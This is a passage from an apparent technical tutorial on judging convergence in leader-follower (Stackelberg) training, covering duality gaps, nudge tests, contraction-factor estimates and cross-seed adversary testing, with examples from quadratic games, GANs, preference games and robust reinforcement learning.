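The developer estimates the leader's gap by freezing the follower and continuing to train the leader. In the quadratic game this gap is ½(x + 2y)², which is 10.58 at (1, 1.8), even though the follower's gap there is only 0.02. If retraining stops too early, the estimate is too low. The leader's gap can also be misleading if the original follower was undertrained, since a leader that has fully adapted to the follower stuck at 0.5 has a gap of zero.

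The sum of the two gaps is the duality gap. Some papers, such as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), divide it by the number of players, so their figures for two-player games are half as large.

In a zero-sum game where the follower always has the same options, the duality gap limits how far the leader is from its best commitment. The follower could play y against any commitment x′, so f(x′, y) is at most V(x′). The lowest loss against the frozen follower is therefore no higher than the lowest value of V, and

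V(x) − min V ≤ follower's gap + leader's gap.

At (1, 1.8) the bound is 10.6, while the true difference is 2.5. The bound fails when constraints are coupled. At the resting point (0, 1) of the earlier example with x + y ≤ 1, both gaps are zero, yet V is 2, above its minimum of 1.75. The bound assumes that the follower can play y = 1 against the better commitment, x = ½, but the constraint rules this out. Two small gaps are evidence of a Nash equilibrium, which need not be a Stackelberg equilibrium in games with coupled constraints.

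A large gap for the leader doesn't necessarily mean that training has failed. In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) trained three kinds of GAN on two image datasets for 200,000 generator steps, then froze each discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more. In all six cases, the generator's loss fell quickly while its images got worse. The original generators were good models, but only when paired with a discriminator that could respond.

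The same can happen at an exact Stackelberg equilibrium. In the second quadratic game, with a = −1, b = c = 2 and moves between −1 and 1, the leader's gap at (0, 0) is 0.5. Gradient descent from x = 0 would miss this gap because the slope there is zero. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues found that this standard way of estimating the duality gap gave values near zero even for GANs that had diverged. Adding a small random change to each player's starting parameters produced clearly positive estimates for the failed runs. They trained the test opponents for 400 steps on images, but fewer than 200 were enough on a small dataset.

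*On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan, 2021) defines the proximal duality gap, which lets the follower respond while the leader retrains but penalizes the follower by λ times the squared distance it moves. A very large λ holds the follower still and gives the ordinary duality gap. With λ = 0, the follower responds freely and the proximal gap becomes V(x) − min V. At (0, 0) in the second quadratic game, the proximal gap falls from 0.5 with a fixed follower to 0.25 at λ = 3, and to zero for any λ up to 1.

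### Duality gaps in preference games

The duality gap in a preference game measures only how hard the policy is to beat under the preference model that defines the game. Cai and colleagues describe a small gap as a formal certificate of approximate alignment, which is too strong because the gap doesn't measure where people's preferences differ from that model.

The gap must also match the order of play. In the earlier cycle among A, B and C, the mixture with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 has a duality gap of zero in the simultaneous game, while always choosing A has a gap of 0.2. But if the follower sees the response before replying, the mixture wins 34.5% of the time and always choosing A wins 40%. A developer who selected policies by the simultaneous gap would therefore choose the mixture, which is the worse commitment in this game.

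*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) plots duality gaps for tabular and neural policies, down to about one in a million, where floating-point precision becomes a limit. Three of the compared algorithms, SPPO, MPO and ONPO, failed despite an extensive search for good settings, because their nested optimisation was slow and unstable. The paper also measures the final policy separately from the average over the run. A developer who plans to release the final policy needs to know that policy's gap.

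### Nudging the leader

The nudge test compares V at the current commitment with V at nearby commitments, solving for the follower again each time. It can show that a run has stopped at the wrong point even when both gaps are zero. In the example with x + y ≤ 1, V(0) = 2 and V(0.1) = 1.91, so the leader should move. If the developer left the follower at y = 1, the loss would appear to rise to 2.01, and x = 0.1 and y = 1 would together violate the shared limit.

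The test should use nudges of several sizes in several directions. In this example, V(−0.1) = 2.01 and V(1) = 2, so neither nudge lowers the leader's loss. In a general-sum game, the follower should maximise its own objective while the developer records the leader's loss. In the example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* where retraining converges to the worst model, a nudge of 0.1 either way lowers the leader's loss by 0.0025. The change is small because the slope of V is zero at the worst model, so the test needs precise measurements.

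Errors by the follower can create or hide an improvement. If the follower falls short of its best payoff by e₀ before the nudge and by e₁ after it, the measured improvement in the coupled example is

0.09 + e₁ − e₀.

A follower that gets only a few training steps after a nudge to the leader's parameters may not have fully adapted to the change. Comparing it with a follower trained throughout the run therefore makes the nudge look better for the leader than it is. Training new followers against both the original and the nudged parameters, with the same initializations and training budget, cancels some of this error.

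Some games allow an estimate that takes less compute. In the tabular game of Formenti and colleagues, the formula for the follower's value after a response contains an average over the reference policy's replies, so one can estimate that value by sampling replies, without training a follower. The estimate is too low on average, especially when the replies that contribute most to the value are rare.

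Choosing a direction is difficult for large networks. With a billion weights, the slope of V along a random direction is typically only about 1/30,000 of its steepest slope. More useful directions include the leader's slope with the reaction term added, the line towards another run's model, and changes to a few settings such as a penalty weight. The developer can also estimate V for saved checkpoints, since an earlier one may be better than the last. If no nudge improves V, the leader may be at a local optimum, but a commitment far from the current one could still be better.

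### Estimating the contraction factor

A developer can use the changes between rounds to estimate how fast the leader is converging, without knowing the equilibrium. In the quadratic game with b = 2, each change is the previous one multiplied by the contraction factor. The table shows runs that start from x = 1, with two different weights for the proximal penalty.

| Penalty λ | Leader's moves | Changes | Factor |
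|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, −0.67, 0.44, −0.30 | −1.67, 1.11, −0.74 | −2/3 |
| 1 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.38 | −2.5, 3.75, −5.63 | −3/2 |

With λ = 2, 18 rounds reduce the error by a factor of more than 1,000, while with λ = 1 the leader diverges. For a model with many parameters, one can divide the length of each change in the parameters by the length of the previous change. The angle between the two changes shows whether the leader is reversing direction.

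If each change in the leader's strategy is at most k times as large as the previous one, with k below one, the strategy's distance from its limit is at most k/(1 − k) times the last change. The size of the last change alone is therefore not enough to decide when to stop. After a change of 0.001, the remaining distance is at most 0.001 when k = 0.5, but could be 0.099 when k = 0.99. Khorsandi and colleagues use a similar geometric bound to prove that retraining converges.

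Early estimates of k are often too low, and so too optimistic, because the fastest-converging directions dominate the first changes. For example, two independent copies of the game with λ = 9, one with b = 2 and the other with b = 0.5, have k = 0.5 and k = 0.875. If both leaders start at 1, the first two changes give a combined estimate of 0.53, which implies that 0.2% of the error would remain after ten rounds. In fact, 19% remains. A developer should estimate k over many later rounds and check that the estimate has stopped rising.

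A falling learning rate can make a run look as if it is converging. If the slope stays at 1 while the learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025, the leader's updates halve each time, although the leader is no closer to a flat point. With plain gradient descent, dividing each update by the learning rate gives the slope. With optimisers that rescale gradients, it is safer to restore an earlier learning rate and see whether the leader starts moving again.

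When a run cycles, the changes between rounds don't shrink, and the leader keeps returning to similar positions. But changes that level off above zero may be only noise. In the handwritten-digit experiment of Balcan and colleagues, weight changes stayed around 0.3 under alternating training and 0.1 under direct minimisation. Comparing models two rounds apart helps distinguish a two-step cycle from noise, because in such a cycle they are much closer together than successive models are.

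Averaging over a cycle may give the wrong answer. Goktas and Greenwald show this for the game with x + y ≤ 0, where the best commitment is ½. A leader that follows the direct slope with step size 1 alternates between x and −x, so the average is 0. If it instead follows the slope of V, starting from ⅛, it alternates between ⅛ and ⅞, so the average is ½.

With a weak follower, a run can also have a convincing contraction factor while converging to the wrong point. In the quadratic game with λ = 2, if the follower never moves from y, the leader approaches −2y with a contraction factor of 2/3, the same factor as in the true game.

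### Other seeds and other runs' adversaries

Repeating the run with different random seeds can reveal several resting points. It is better to compare the runs by their estimated V than by their weights, because two networks with very different weights can behave alike. Agreement between seeds is only weak evidence of a good result. In the example with x + y ≤ 1, alternating best responses reach the same wrong point from every start, and a weak adversary can make every seed look equally good.

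A developer can also test the leader from each run against the adversaries from every run, without further training. With five seeds, this takes 25 evaluations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) reports such a test. Agents trained with a single adversary scored well against that adversary but very poorly against one from any other seed, while agents trained with three adversaries were generally robust. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), one wind-farm controller performed well without an attack and against one adversary, but against four others it produced little more power than a baseline that didn't steer the turbines.

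Robust training can work for some seeds and fail for others, which an average over seeds would hide. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) describes training new adversaries against policies that had already undergone adversarial training. Policies from three seeds remained robust, but those that the earlier training had failed to protect were still vulnerable.

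### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| New followers cause much more loss | The original follower is undertrained or stuck on one peak | Give it more steps and starts, or train with several adversaries |
| Only the leader's gap is large | The leader is still far from settling, or the Stackelberg equilibrium isn't a Nash equilibrium | Run the nudge test before changing the training |
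| Both gaps are small, but a nudge lowers V | The leader's slope omits the follower's reaction | Add the reaction or multiplier term |
| Changes reverse direction without shrinking | The leader overshoots | Raise the proximal penalty, or speed up the follower if both take gradient steps |
| Changes grow in one direction | The follower's reply pushes the leader away | Follow the slope of V, since a proximal penalty won't help |
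| Changes shrink only as the learning rate falls | The schedule is stopping the run | Restore the learning rate and continue |
| Changes shrink slowly at a constant learning rate | The contraction factor is close to one | Run longer, or lower the proximal penalty cautiously |
| Seeds reach different values of V | There are several resting points | Test all the leaders against the same adversaries and keep the one with the lowest worst-case loss |
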